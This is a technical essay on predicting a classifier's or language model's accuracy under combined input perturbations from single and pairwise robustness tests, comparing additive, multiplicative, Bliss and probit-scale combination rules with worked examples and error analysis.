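# Predicting a model's accuracy under combined perturbations from tests of one or two at a time

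## The question, and why all combinations cannot be tested

A traffic-sign classifier takes a small camera image and returns the type of sign in it. Engineers test its robustness, meaning how often it still gives the right answer when something degrades the image. They blur a set of test images and measure the accuracy, then do the same with darkened copies of the original images and with copies that imitate a video compression fault, which shifts parts of the picture out of place. But a car at dusk with a badly focused camera and a poor video link faces all three problems in the same image, and these separate tests don't measure the model's accuracy on such images.

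A particular combination of disturbances can be tested directly, but there are too many to test them all, because their number grows exponentially with the number of disturbances. Researchers have therefore asked whether tests of one or two disturbances at a time are enough to predict what three or more will do together.

Perturbations often occur together because they share a cause. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (Drenkow, Paul and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of photography in low light. To compensate, the camera can open its aperture, which leaves less of the scene in focus. It can also expose for longer, which blurs anything that moves, or raise the sensor's sensitivity, which adds noise. A setting that reduces one fault may increase another, and there is not always a good compromise, so a night-time image can have all three faults.

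Testing perturbations one at a time does not establish a model's accuracy on images that combine them. In the traffic-sign benchmark *CURE-TSR* (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), darkening reduced the models' accuracy by a few percent at most. Severe Gaussian blur reduced it by at least 27%, and compression errors reduced it by at least 30% at the mildest level and 46% at the strongest. Darkening did little harm because a preprocessing step normalised the images, but we cannot tell from twelve separate tests whether that step still helps when blur has already removed the edges of the sign. These models were small by present standards, but the same problem arises with large ones.

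### Terms

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to a model's input or operating conditions that should leave the correct answer unchanged. A *corruption* is a perturbation that degrades the input, such as blur. Rewording a question is a perturbation but not a corruption. A perturbation's *severity level* is its strength, often given as a whole number from 0 to 5, where 0 means no perturbation.

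A *configuration* assigns a severity level to each perturbation under study. If the perturbations are darkening, compression error and blur, in that sequence, then (2, 4, 0) means darkening at level 2, compression error at level 4 and no blur. The *order* of a configuration is the number of its levels above zero, so (2, 4, 0) has order two. Low order means one or two, and high order means three or more. Two or more perturbations on the same input form a *compound perturbation*.

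The quantity to predict is the *robustness score*, the fraction of test inputs that the model handles correctly under one configuration. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, whose system trains a predictor on single and pairwise tests, write it as

$$r_\sigma = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \mathbf{1}\big[M(\pi_\sigma(x_i)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $D$ is the set of test inputs, $x_i$ is one input and $y_i$ is its correct answer. The function $\pi_\sigma$ applies the perturbations of configuration $\sigma$, $M$ is the model, and the bracket is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. One of their experiments uses 12,630 images of 43 kinds of traffic sign, so a model that identifies 10,104 of them correctly at (2, 4, 0) scores 0.80. The score at (0, 0, 0) is the *clean accuracy*, which was 97.6% for the network they tested.

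Severity levels can be a poor guide to how much a perturbation lowers accuracy. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. On one of its two datasets, the strongest reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowered it by 8.1. Mild glass blur sometimes lowered accuracy more than stronger glass blur did. Perturbations at the same level can therefore differ in difficulty, and a higher level does not always make the task harder. A prediction method that treats the levels as a common scale can be wrong even about a single perturbation.

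A perturbation can also violate the requirement that the correct answer stay the same. Temel and colleagues point out that a severe enough compression error moves the sign out of the cropped image, leaving nothing to recognise.

### Benchmarks that test one perturbation at a time

Most robustness benchmarks are modelled on ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The types fall into four families (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts), and each type has five severity levels, which makes 75 separate tests.

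To compare models, they add up a model's error rates $E$ over the five levels $s$ of a corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early image classifier:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Dividing by AlexNet's error makes corruptions of unequal difficulty more comparable. Fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. The average of the 15 ratios is called the mean Corruption Error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later and stronger network, had an mCE of 76.7%, so its error on a corruption was on average about three quarters of AlexNet's.

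An average like this can give the same score to a model with moderate errors everywhere and one that copes well except in fog. Saxena and colleagues make a similar complaint about mean accuracy, and report each model's worst drop separately for that reason. The 75 separate results are available, but ImageNet-C has no test that pairs, say, fog with motion blur. (Strictly, its files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so its noise test is a test of noise plus slight compression.) Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as the expected accuracy over a set of corruptions weighted by how often they occur in the world, a definition that would also cover fog with motion blur. Drenkow and colleagues add that mCE is useful when distortions occur independently, but cannot isolate the effect of one factor while others interact with it.

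Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found in *LAION-C* that recent models' scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off, and that the huge image collections used to train those models already contain blur and compression artefacts. The one-at-a-time design is still in use. LAION-C, their replacement for ImageNet-C, applies six new distortions singly, at five levels each. Saxena and colleagues use 133 settings, each a single change to the image. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes four altered copies of each road image, one each for glare, fog, motion blur and lens occlusion.

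Researchers outside vision also test perturbations one at a time. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools, under three separate perturbations: tool failures, an altered environment (with renamed parameters, for example) and reworded instructions. For each perturbation, they divide the accuracy by the unperturbed accuracy and cap the ratio at 1. They then average the three ratios. None of these tests measures accuracy when a tool fails and the instructions are reworded in the same task.

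Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, apply one corruption at a time because it makes the source of a change easier to interpret. They acknowledge that mixed degradations may be closer to some conditions of use. Testing corruptions singly also requires fewer evaluations. Saxena and colleagues ran each model on a fifth of the questions in their datasets to keep 135 evaluations manageable. Testing every pair of their 42 graded corruptions, with each corruption at three levels, would add 7,749 more.

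### Counting the configurations

Suppose there are $k$ perturbations with $m$ non-zero levels each. Every perturbation then has $m+1$ possible settings, counting "absent", and the number of configurations is $(m+1)^k$. To count those of a given order $j$, choose which $j$ perturbations are present and then a level for each:

$$N_j = \binom{k}{j} m^j$$

This gives $km$ configurations of order one and $\binom{k}{2}m^2$ of order two. With three perturbations at five levels each, there is 1 clean configuration, 15 with a single perturbation, 75 with two and 125 with all three, which makes 216 in total. A fourth perturbation raises the total to 1,296.

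These counts assume that the order in which the tester applies the perturbations does not matter, but it often does. For example, blurring a noisy image smooths the noise, while noise added after the blur stays sharp. If order matters, a configuration with $j$ perturbations becomes $j!$ different tests, and the 216 become 1 + 15 + 2 × 75 + 6 × 125 = 916, as Arif and colleagues calculate.

| Perturbations (five non-zero levels each) | Order one | Order two | Order three or more | Total with the clean case | Total if sequence matters |
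|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 75 | 125 | 216 | 916 |
| 4 | 20 | 150 | 1,125 | 1,296 | 18,321 |
| 10 | 50 | 1,125 | 60,465,000 | 60,466,176 | about 43 trillion |

Testing each of these configurations requires running the model on every image. For ten perturbations on the 12,630 traffic-sign images, the 1,175 low-order tests require about 15 million model runs, which would take roughly four hours at a thousand images a second. Testing all 60 million configurations at the same speed would take 24 years, not counting the time to alter the images. Ten is also a modest number of perturbations. Combining the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C at five levels gives about 470 billion configurations.

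Software testers also face too many combinations to test. They deal with this partly by using covering arrays, which are small sets of tests in which every combination of values of any $t$ factors appears at least once. Covering arrays are designed to expose failures, but they do not provide an estimate of the score for the configurations they leave out.

The table also shows how much harder prediction gets as $k$ grows. With three perturbations, testers who have run every configuration up to order two have measured 91 of 216, and the predictor has to estimate the other 58%. With ten, they have measured about 0.002%. Good results on three or four perturbations are encouraging for ten, but they come from a much easier problem.

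### What exactly to predict

A developer who asks how a model will do under combined perturbations may want the score of one configuration, such as darkening at level 2 with compression error at level 4 and blur at level 3. Or the developer may care about a whole region, such as every configuration with blur at level 3 or above. Arif and colleagues define the score of a region $\Theta$ containing $N$ configurations as the plain average

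$$R(\Theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_{\sigma_i}$$

Average accuracy over a region is easier to predict than accuracy on a single configuration, because overestimates cancel underestimates. If a method predicts 0.70 for one configuration and 0.50 for another, and the true score of both is 0.60, the predicted average is right even though each prediction is off by 0.10. A region may also include configurations that the testers have already measured, which reduces the error further. In the three-perturbation case, they have already measured 42% of the 216 configurations. The formula gives every configuration equal weight, so the average matches accuracy on the road only if the car meets all of them equally often, which is unlikely.

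Sometimes the developer needs to know what will happen on one particular input, which neither a configuration's score nor a regional average can show. Sawada and Kasahara (2026) explain why in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, using models that control robots. Suppose two perturbations each leave a robot with a 75% success rate. If both cause failure from the same quarter of the starting positions, the robot passes both separate tests in 75% of cases. If they cause failure from different quarters, it passes both in only 50%. Even in a case where the robot succeeds under each perturbation alone, it may fail when they are combined, which is called an *emergent failure*. In a *compensated success*, the robot fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under the combination. When emergent failures and compensated successes are about equally frequent, they cancel in the overall score,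 so a method can predict that score accurately and still be wrong about many individual cases.

### From singles to pairs, and from pairs to higher orders

Predicting pairs from single tests is a different inference from predicting triples from pairs, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A tester with only single results has to assume a rule for how two perturbations combine. The *interaction* is the gap between the observed score and the score that a stated rule predicts. A tester who has measured the pairs knows the interactions between two perturbations, and to predict triples has to assume that combining three adds little interaction beyond what the pairs showed.

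Predicting pairs from single tests can fail even when predicting triples from pairs works, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose a classifier with perfect clean accuracy scores 0.90 under blur, 0.90 under darkness and only 0.40 under both. Multiplying the single scores would give 0.81. If compression error removes a fifth of the remaining successes whatever else is present, the tester can still use the pairs to predict the correct score of 0.32 for all three. Now suppose a classifier scores 0.90 under each of the three perturbations and 0.81 under each pair, as multiplication predicts, but 0.10 under all three. A prediction from the pairs would then be too high by more than 60 percentage points.

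Published experiments differ in which of these inferences they test. Arif and colleagues train their predictor on single perturbations and pairs, then check it on combinations of three and four, which tests the step from pairs to larger combinations. Sawada and Kasahara compare six single perturbations with all six at once and measure no pairs. If the single results mispredict the combined result in such a design, we can't tell whether pairwise tests would have been enough to correct the prediction.

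## Predicting a combination from single perturbations

Several plausible rules predict accuracy under combined perturbations from single-perturbation tests, and their predictions on the same data can differ by tens of percentage points. Below, $r_0$ is the accuracy without perturbations, $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the accuracies under perturbations $a$ and $b$ alone, and $\hat r_{ab}$ is the predicted accuracy under both.

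### Adding the losses

The simplest rule subtracts both losses from the clean accuracy:

$$\hat r_{ab} = r_0-(r_0-r_a)-(r_0-r_b) = r_a+r_b-r_0$$

If blur lowers a model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and darkness lowers it by 15, adding the two losses gives a predicted drop of 25 points for the combination. This is correct if blur and darkness make the model fail on entirely different inputs and the combination makes it fail on no others. The sum can't be correct for large losses, since two perturbations that each lower accuracy by 60 points would give a predicted accuracy below zero.

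Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, use this rule as a baseline for models that take text, images and audio together. They damage one or more of these channels, for example by deleting words or adding visual noise, and compare the observed score with the additive prediction. Across four models and four kinds of combination, all 16 average differences were positive, so combined damage lowered scores less than the rule predicted, though five of the differences were not statistically significant. The differences varied widely in size. With text and images damaged, Gemini 3 Flash scored 11.5 points above the prediction on average and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 0.9 points above it.

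Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation*, make the same comparison for language models. They rewrite questions to imitate the grammar of people who learned English as a second language, then add typing errors. On GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, the average difference from the additive prediction was about 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 5.7 across models and settings. They treat the difference as descriptive only, because scores are bounded. If a model has already lost most of its accuracy, it cannot fall much further, so the combined damage can look mild.

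### Multiplying the scores

Another rule multiplies the single scores:

$$\hat r_{ab} = r_a \, r_b$$

Arif and colleagues illustrate it with three perturbations on which a model scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the perturbations act independently, they expect a score of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 under all three. (They propose a chi-squared test on measured pairs to check the independence.)

A score of 0.9 under blur reflects both how often the model is right to begin with and how often blur spoils a right answer. Multiplying the scores therefore counts the model's clean errors once for every perturbation. If clean accuracy is 0.9 and two perturbations are harmless, the model scores 0.9 under each, and the rule gives 0.81 for the pair, although the model's accuracy hasn't changed. With ten harmless perturbations, the prediction falls to 0.35. The error is smaller for a more accurate model, but not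 zero. For a network with a clean accuracy of 97.6%, like the traffic-sign classifier that Arif and colleagues tested, three harmless perturbations would give a prediction of 93.0%.

To correct this, start with the inputs that the model gets right when they are clean, which are a fraction $r_0$ of the total. If a perturbation never turns a wrong answer into a right one, then $r_a/r_0$ of these inputs survive perturbation $a$, and $r_b/r_0$ survive $b$. Now assume that $b$ removes the same fraction of the inputs that survived $a$ as it removes when it acts alone. The score under both is then

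$$\hat r_{ab} = r_0 \times \frac{r_a}{r_0} \times \frac{r_b}{r_0} = \frac{r_a\,r_b}{r_0}$$

Each further perturbation multiplies the result by the ratio of accuracy under that perturbation to clean accuracy. This relative product is the *independence prediction*. It correctly gives 0.9 for the two harmless perturbations. In the example of Arif and colleagues, a clean accuracy of 0.95 would raise the prediction for all three perturbations from 0.504 to 0.558. Some benchmarks already report the numbers needed for this calculation. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning about images, gives each loss as a fraction of clean accuracy, and subtracting that fraction from 1 gives the ratio.

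Multiple-choice tests need one more correction, because a model that has lost all useful information still guesses some answers correctly. *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (Wang and Bagci, 2026) subtracts the chance level from both the damaged and the clean score before dividing. Suppose a model scores 0.85 on clean four-option questions and 0.55 under each of three perturbations. The relative product predicts 0.23 under all three together, which is below the chance level of 0.25. With the correction, each perturbation halves the score above chance, and the prediction is 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.5³ = 0.325.

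Pharmacologists call the relative product *Bliss independence*. According to *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy*, two drugs are independent if the fraction of organisms unaffected by both is the product of the fractions unaffected by each. If the drugs affect fractions $f_a$ and $f_b$ separately, the combination affects $f_a+f_b-f_af_b$, where subtracting the last term avoids double-counting organisms that each drug would have affected on its own. *Additive Dose Response Models* divides by the response of untreated cells, which corresponds to dividing by clean accuracy. Bliss independence defines what "no interaction" would look like, so its use in pharmacology is not evidence that drugs behave this way, and it is even weaker grounds for thinking that image corruptions do.

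The additive prediction and the relative product are nearly equal when losses are small. The relative product is higher by $(r_0-r_a)(r_0-r_b)/r_0$. With perfect clean accuracy, the difference is 0.25 points for two losses of 5 points each and 9 points for two losses of 30 points each.

### Taking the weakest single score

A third possibility is that the harsher perturbation does all the damage:

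$$\hat r_{ab} = \min(r_a, r_b)$$

This holds if every input that the milder perturbation breaks is one that the harsher perturbation breaks anyway, and the combination breaks nothing new.

Bliss's original formula covers both this case and the product. As the review *Drug Combinations* presents it, the fraction affected by two drugs is

$$E_{ab} = E_a + E_b(1-E_a)(1-\rho)$$

where $a$ is the more potent drug and $\rho$ is the correlation between susceptibility to one drug and susceptibility to the other. When $\rho=0$ the formula gives the product rule. When $\rho=1$ the second drug adds nothing, and the prediction is the effect of the stronger drug alone. Two accuracy figures don't reveal $\rho$, but a tester who has kept the result for each input can simply count the inputs that passed both. Sawada and Kasahara compute this count as well as the product of the success rates, and take the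 difference as a measure of the dependence between the single tests.

Even an exact count can be a bad prediction, because it leaves out emergent failures. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot control, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 87.5% of attempts under one change to the task and 99.2% under another, but in only 12.9% under both. If the tests used the same cases, at least 86.7% of cases passed both single tests, so most of the combined failures are emergent. All five policies tested on this pair of changes scored between 9% and 13%, or about one in eight. The benchmark has eight evaluation tasks, so the combination may have made seven of them close to impossible for any of these policies.

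*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports the difference between the combined score and the weakest single score, and warns that a negative difference does not establish an interaction. Two independent perturbations that each score 0.9 would give a combined score of about 0.81, which is below the weakest single score. The weakest single score is better used as an optimistic reference point than as a forecast.

### Adding effects on a hidden scale

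All the rules so far assume that a perturbation makes the model fail on some inputs and has no effect on the rest. But blur could also leave a correct answer unchanged while weakening it enough that a little noise would change it. Accuracy under blur alone would not show this.

A simple model makes the point. Give each input a *margin*, a number that measures how securely the model gets it right, and let the model succeed when the margin is positive. Across the test set, the margins follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Each perturbation lowers every margin by exactly 1, whatever else is present. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the score with $k$ perturbations is

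$$r_k = \Phi(2-k)$$

The true scores are 0.977 on clean inputs, 0.841 with one perturbation, 0.500 with two and 0.159 with three. A tester who knows only the first two scores and uses the relative product predicts 0.841²/0.977 = 0.724 for two perturbations and 0.624 for three. The prediction for three is almost four times the true score, even though the perturbations in this model don't influence each other.

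The missing successes come from inputs with margins between 1 and 2, which make up 34% of the test set. The model gets these inputs right under either perturbation alone but wrong under both. Each perturbation alone causes errors on exactly the same inputs, those with margins between 0 and 1, so a tester who compared the failures case by case would conclude that the second perturbation adds nothing.

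To predict correctly here, the tester has to convert each score to the hidden scale, add the effects there and convert back:

$$g(\hat r_{ab}) = g(r_a)+g(r_b)-g(r_0)$$

The function $g$ maps scores between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The *probit* is $g(r)=\Phi^{-1}(r)$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 0.977 into 2 and 0.841 into 1, so the prediction is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. The *log-odds* is $g(r)=\ln\frac{r}{1-r}$, which has a similar shape but different tails.

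| Rule | Predicted for two | Predicted for three |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest single score | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Relative product | 0.724 | 0.624 |
| Raw product | 0.708 | 0.596 |
| Adding the losses | 0.705 | 0.570 |
| Adding on the log-odds scale | 0.396 | 0.075 |
| Adding on the probit scale | 0.500 | 0.159 |
| True score | 0.500 | 0.159 |

The probit rule is exact because the example was built with normal margins. The log-odds rule uses the same idea with a slightly different curve, and its prediction for two perturbations is 10 points too low. So the tester needs roughly the right hidden scale, not just the knowledge that one exists.

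The example also shows why losses often accelerate with severity and then level off. Adding five perturbations one at a time lowers accuracy by 13.6, 34.1, 34.1, 13.6 and then 2.1 points. Few inputs start near the threshold, so the first perturbation causes few failures. The next two push most inputs across. After that, few successes remain to be lost, so a perturbation that would be very damaging on its own seems almost harmless when it comes last. This is called the *floor effect*. The same pattern would appear if the five steps were increasing severity levels of a single perturbation.

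The GSM8K results of Liu and colleagues show the early part of this curve. They added typing errors at rates of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. GPT-5.2 lost 1.2 points when the rate rose from 0.1 to 0.4, and 3.3 when it rose by the same amount to 0.7. LLaMA-3-8B lost 5.0 and then 11.1, and the other two models also lost more on the second increase. Kang and colleagues, who tested severities up to 70, likewise found that losses from deleted words, shuffled words and visual noise steepened past severity 30 in all 14 models they examined.

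Some direct evidence that margins predict failure comes from studying damage to a model's weights rather than its inputs. Wang and Bagci damaged eight language models in seven ways, including random noise and the pruning used to make models smaller. They measured a task's margin as the average gap in log-probability, before any damage, between the correct answer and the most probable wrong one. In every model, tasks with small margins tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations between 0.58 and 0.73. For individual facts, the margin correlated at only 0.09 to 0.13 with whether the model still answered correctly after compression. A threshold model may therefore describe average scores reasonably well without identifying which inputs will fail.

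### Interaction depends on the rule

In the threshold example, the observed score under two perturbations is 0.224 below the relative product, exactly equal to the probit prediction, and 0.104 above the log-odds prediction. The same data therefore show a harmful interaction under the first rule, none under the second, and a beneficial one under the third. A claim that two perturbations interact is incomplete without the rule and the scale.

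Whether two effects interact can depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, define interaction as a failure of separate effects to add up, and call it *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes them add. In a lung cancer study they use as an example, smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7 and heavy asbestos exposure by 10.2, compared with people exposed to neither. People exposed to both had 43.1 times the risk. Multiplying the separate risks would give 221.3, so on that scale the two exposures seem to weaken each other. Adding the excess risks gives 30.9, which was statistically consistent with the data. Berrington de González and Cox conclude that these results can't settle which description is right, since there is rarely outside evidence in favour of one scale.

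If a perturbation lowers accuracy when it acts alone but raises it when another is present, no transformation that preserves the ranking of scores can make the effects additive. Kang and colleagues found this pattern when they combined word deletion with image noise. Deleting more words normally lowers accuracy. Going from severity 30 to severity 70, for example, took Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus from 72.2% to 64.1%. But when the images were also very noisy, the same change in the text raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. Accuracy rose in all 14 models, though never by more than 3.6 points, or about ten of the 273 questions. Chance alone would rarely produce such agreement among unrelated models, but some of these models are related, which weakens the argument a little. Kang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the rise occurs because models rely less on text that is obviously broken.

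### Choosing a default

The threshold example favours the hidden scale because it was designed to. Real results can favour the other rules. In the GSM8K experiment, GPT-5.2 scored 96.8% on clean problems, 91.0% with the heaviest typing errors and 71.7% after rewriting in the style that imitates Arabic speakers' English. For LLaMA-3-8B, the corresponding scores were 76.9%, 58.1% and 54.5%. Applying each rule to these figures gives the following predictions for typing errors and rewriting together:

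| Rule | GPT-5.2 | LLaMA-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest single score | 71.7% | 54.5% |
| Relative product | 67.4% | 41.2% |
| Adding the losses | 65.9% | 35.7% |
| Raw product | 65.2% | 31.7% |
| Adding on the probit scale | 52.5% | 33.8% |
| Adding on the log-odds scale | 45.9% | 33.3% |
| Observed | 64.6% | 37.2% |

Adding the losses predicts both models' scores well, and for GPT-5.2 the prediction is within about two points of the observed score in all eight rewriting styles at this typing-error rate. The raw product is slightly more accurate for GPT-5.2 in the case shown, but only because counting the clean errors twice happens to move the prediction closer to the observed score. For LLaMA-3-8B, which makes more clean errors, the raw product's prediction is 5.5 points too low. The hidden-scale rules predict scores that are far too low for GPT-5.2.

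A likely reason is that the rewriting made some of the questions unanswerable. Liu and colleagues had people compare the rewritten prompts with the originals, and 60% to 73% of the rewrites, depending on the style, kept both the meaning and the key information. Losing a necessary number makes a problem unsolvable, however secure the model's answer was before, but a problem that keeps all its numbers may be hardly any harder. The relative product or the additive rule fits this all-or-nothing damage better than a uniform shift in margins does.

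The relative product is therefore a reasonable default when perturbations damage different things and each one either ruins an input or leaves it mostly intact. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compared three rules for a similar problem in genetics, predicting the growth rate of a double mutant from those of the single mutants. It used data from a collection of more than 20 million yeast strains with one or two mutations. Where the healthier of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the product rule was typically too high by 0.8%, the minimum rule too high by 16.8%, and the additive rule too low by 9.8%. The product rule did worse for pairs of genes involved in the same biological process. However, a growth rate is not a pass-or-fail score, so a threshold like the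 one in the margin example need not arise, and the yeast results are little guide to how often such thresholds arise in AI models.

*The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a paper on antibiotics, explains that Bliss meant his independence rule for drugs with different targets, while *Loewe additivity* applies to drugs that share one. Under Loewe additivity, the second drug counts as an extra dose of the first. Some image corruptions combine this way. Two Gaussian blurs with widths of 3 and 4 pixels are equivalent to one blur with a width of 5, so the best prediction for the pair is the measured score at width 5. Multiplying the two scores would be right only if accuracy fell exponentially, a limitation that *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* also notes for Bliss independence.

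The weakest single score is most plausible as a prediction for the combination when an input carries the same evidence more than once. Kang and colleagues tested two Gemini models with combined damage, and neither scored lower on any combination than on its most harmful component alone, perhaps because the text, images and audio often pointed to the same answer. These results may be somewhat too favorable, since the annotators removed damaged images and sounds that they could no longer interpret.

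A hidden scale makes sense when single-perturbation scores fall faster and faster with severity and the perturbations degrade the same evidence, as blur and noise both do to the edges of a traffic sign. However, its predictions depend heavily on the clean error rate, which is hard to measure for a good model. Suppose a model scores 0.90 under each of two perturbations. With a clean accuracy of 0.990, the probit rule predicts 0.59 for the pair, and with 0.995 it predicts 0.49. The relative product changes only from 0.818 to 0.814. In a test set of a thousand images, that difference in clean accuracy is five images, which a few wrong labels could account for.

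## Predicting higher orders from pairs

The usual way to predict higher orders from pairs is to ignore any effect that appears only when three or more perturbations are present.

### Splitting a score by order

To make this precise, fix one severity level for each perturbation and choose a scale $g$, such as the logarithm or the probit. Write $y_0=g(r_0)$ for the clean accuracy on that scale, $y_a=g(r_a)$ for the score under perturbation $a$, and so on. Each result then splits into parts:

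$$e_a = y_a-y_0$$
$$e_{ab} = y_{ab}-y_0-e_a-e_b$$
$$e_{abc} = y_{abc}-y_0-(e_a+e_b+e_c)-(e_{ab}+e_{ac}+e_{bc})$$

Here $e_a$ is a single effect, $e_{ab}$ is a pairwise interaction, and $e_{abc}$ is what remains of the triple after subtracting all lower-order terms. For example, suppose a model scores 0.95 on clean images, 0.85 under blur, 0.80 under noise and 0.60 under both. On the raw scale, the single effects are −0.10 for blur and −0.15 for noise, and the pairwise interaction is −0.10.

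Mathematicians call this the *anchored decomposition* because it measures every effect from one reference point, here the clean input. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) traces it back at least to work by Sobol' in 1969. The parts always add up to the observed score, so any set of results can be split this way.

Predicting from pairs means setting $e_{abc}$ and all higher terms to zero. Engineers often do this to approximate simulations that are slow to run. *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy* (2025) explains that stopping at second order is popular because it greatly reduces computation and is usually accurate enough. That experience comes from physical systems, and the mathematics does not guarantee the same accuracy for a neural network.

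### The formula on the log scale

On the log scale, adding effects means multiplying ratios of scores, so this method extends the relative product. For $k$ perturbations, adding up the clean term, the single effects and the pairwise interactions gives

$$\log \hat r = \sum_{i<j}\log r_{ij}-(k-2)\sum_i \log r_i+\frac{(k-1)(k-2)}{2}\log r_0$$

Each pair score appears once. Each single score appears once in its own effect and is subtracted in $k-1$ interactions, so its coefficient is $1-(k-1)=-(k-2)$. The clean accuracy appears once by itself, is subtracted in $k$ single effects and is added back in $k(k-1)/2$ interactions, which gives the last coefficient. For three perturbations, the formula reduces to

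$$\hat r_{abc}=\frac{r_{ab}\,r_{ac}\,r_{bc}\,r_0}{r_a\,r_b\,r_c}$$

The tester must measure each pair at the severity levels used in the target configuration. If every pair's accuracy exactly matches the relative product's prediction, the formula also gives the relative product for the triple.

In the threshold example, where every perturbation lowers every input's margin by the same amount, the scores are 0.977 on clean inputs, 0.841 with one perturbation and 0.500 with two. The formula predicts 0.205 for three, and the true score is 0.159. Setting the third-order term to zero on the raw scale instead gives −0.047, an impossible score.

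| Method | Predicted for three | Predicted for four |
|---|---|---|
| Relative product of single scores | 0.624 | 0.537 |
| Pairs, raw scale | −0.047 | −0.799 |
| Pairs, log scale | 0.205 | 0.058 |
| Pairs, log-odds scale | 0.224 | 0.112 |
| Pairs, probit scale | 0.159 | 0.023 |
| True score | 0.159 | 0.023 |

Measuring the pairs reduces the error for three perturbations from 46 points to less than 5, even though the log scale is the wrong one here. But the errors grow as more perturbations are combined, and for four, the log-scale prediction is two and a half times the true score.

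The log scale keeps predictions above zero but not below one. Suppose clean accuracy is perfect and three perturbations all make the model fail on the same half of the images. Accuracy is then 0.5 under any one, any two or all three of them, but the formula predicts 0.5³/0.5³ = 1 for all three. Each pairwise interaction corrects for counting the same loss twice, and the three corrections together cancel all three losses. With a fourth such perturbation, the formula predicts an accuracy of 4.

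### How sampling error grows

Every measured score has sampling error, and the formula multiplies these errors by its coefficients. For six perturbations, it adds the logs of the 15 pair scores, subtracts four times the log of each single score, and adds ten times the log of the clean accuracy. A small error in the clean accuracy therefore has a large effect on the prediction.

The size of the problem depends on whether the tester uses the same inputs in every test. Take a model with a clean accuracy of 0.95 that scores 0.85 under each perturbation alone, and suppose each perturbation independently ruins the same fraction of the right answers. Each pair then scores 0.761. With 1,000 inputs per test, the standard error of $\log r$ is approximately $\sqrt{(1-r)/(1000\,r)}$, and combining these errors gives the following standard errors for the prediction, in percentage points:

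| Perturbations | Coefficient of each single score | Coefficient of clean accuracy | Predicted score | Standard error, separate inputs | Standard error, same inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0.680 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 3 | 0.609 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | −4 | 10 | 0.487 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | −8 | 36 | 0.312 | 13.8 | 1.4 |

If each test uses a fresh sample, the error at ten perturbations is more than 40% of the predicted score. Using the same 1,000 inputs for every test keeps the error around 1.5 points, about the same as testing the combination directly on 1,000 inputs. Reusing the inputs helps because an unusually easy sample then raises all the scores together, and the positive and negative coefficients cancel most of the excess.

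Statisticians recommend the same practice for comparing two models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes using shared questions as a "free" way to reduce variance when the same questions tend to be hard for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero if the two sets of results are perfectly correlated. The table's last column shows a favourable case because it assumes that the model fails on an input under a pair of perturbations exactly when it fails under at least one of them alone. If pairs often cause failures on other inputs, less of the error cancels.

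Biologists have run into the same problem when predicting the effects of combined mutations. Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*, describe how measurement errors "snowball" at higher orders when researchers compute each interaction by subtraction from a reference protein. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, agree that subtraction is very sensitive to noise, but point out that least-squares fitting avoids most of the problem by averaging each effect over many combinations. This doesn't help a tester who has only singles and pairs at one severity level. With three perturbations there are seven results and seven unknown terms, so least squares gives the same answer as subtraction. Averaging would require some higher-order tests or an assumption about how effects change with severity.

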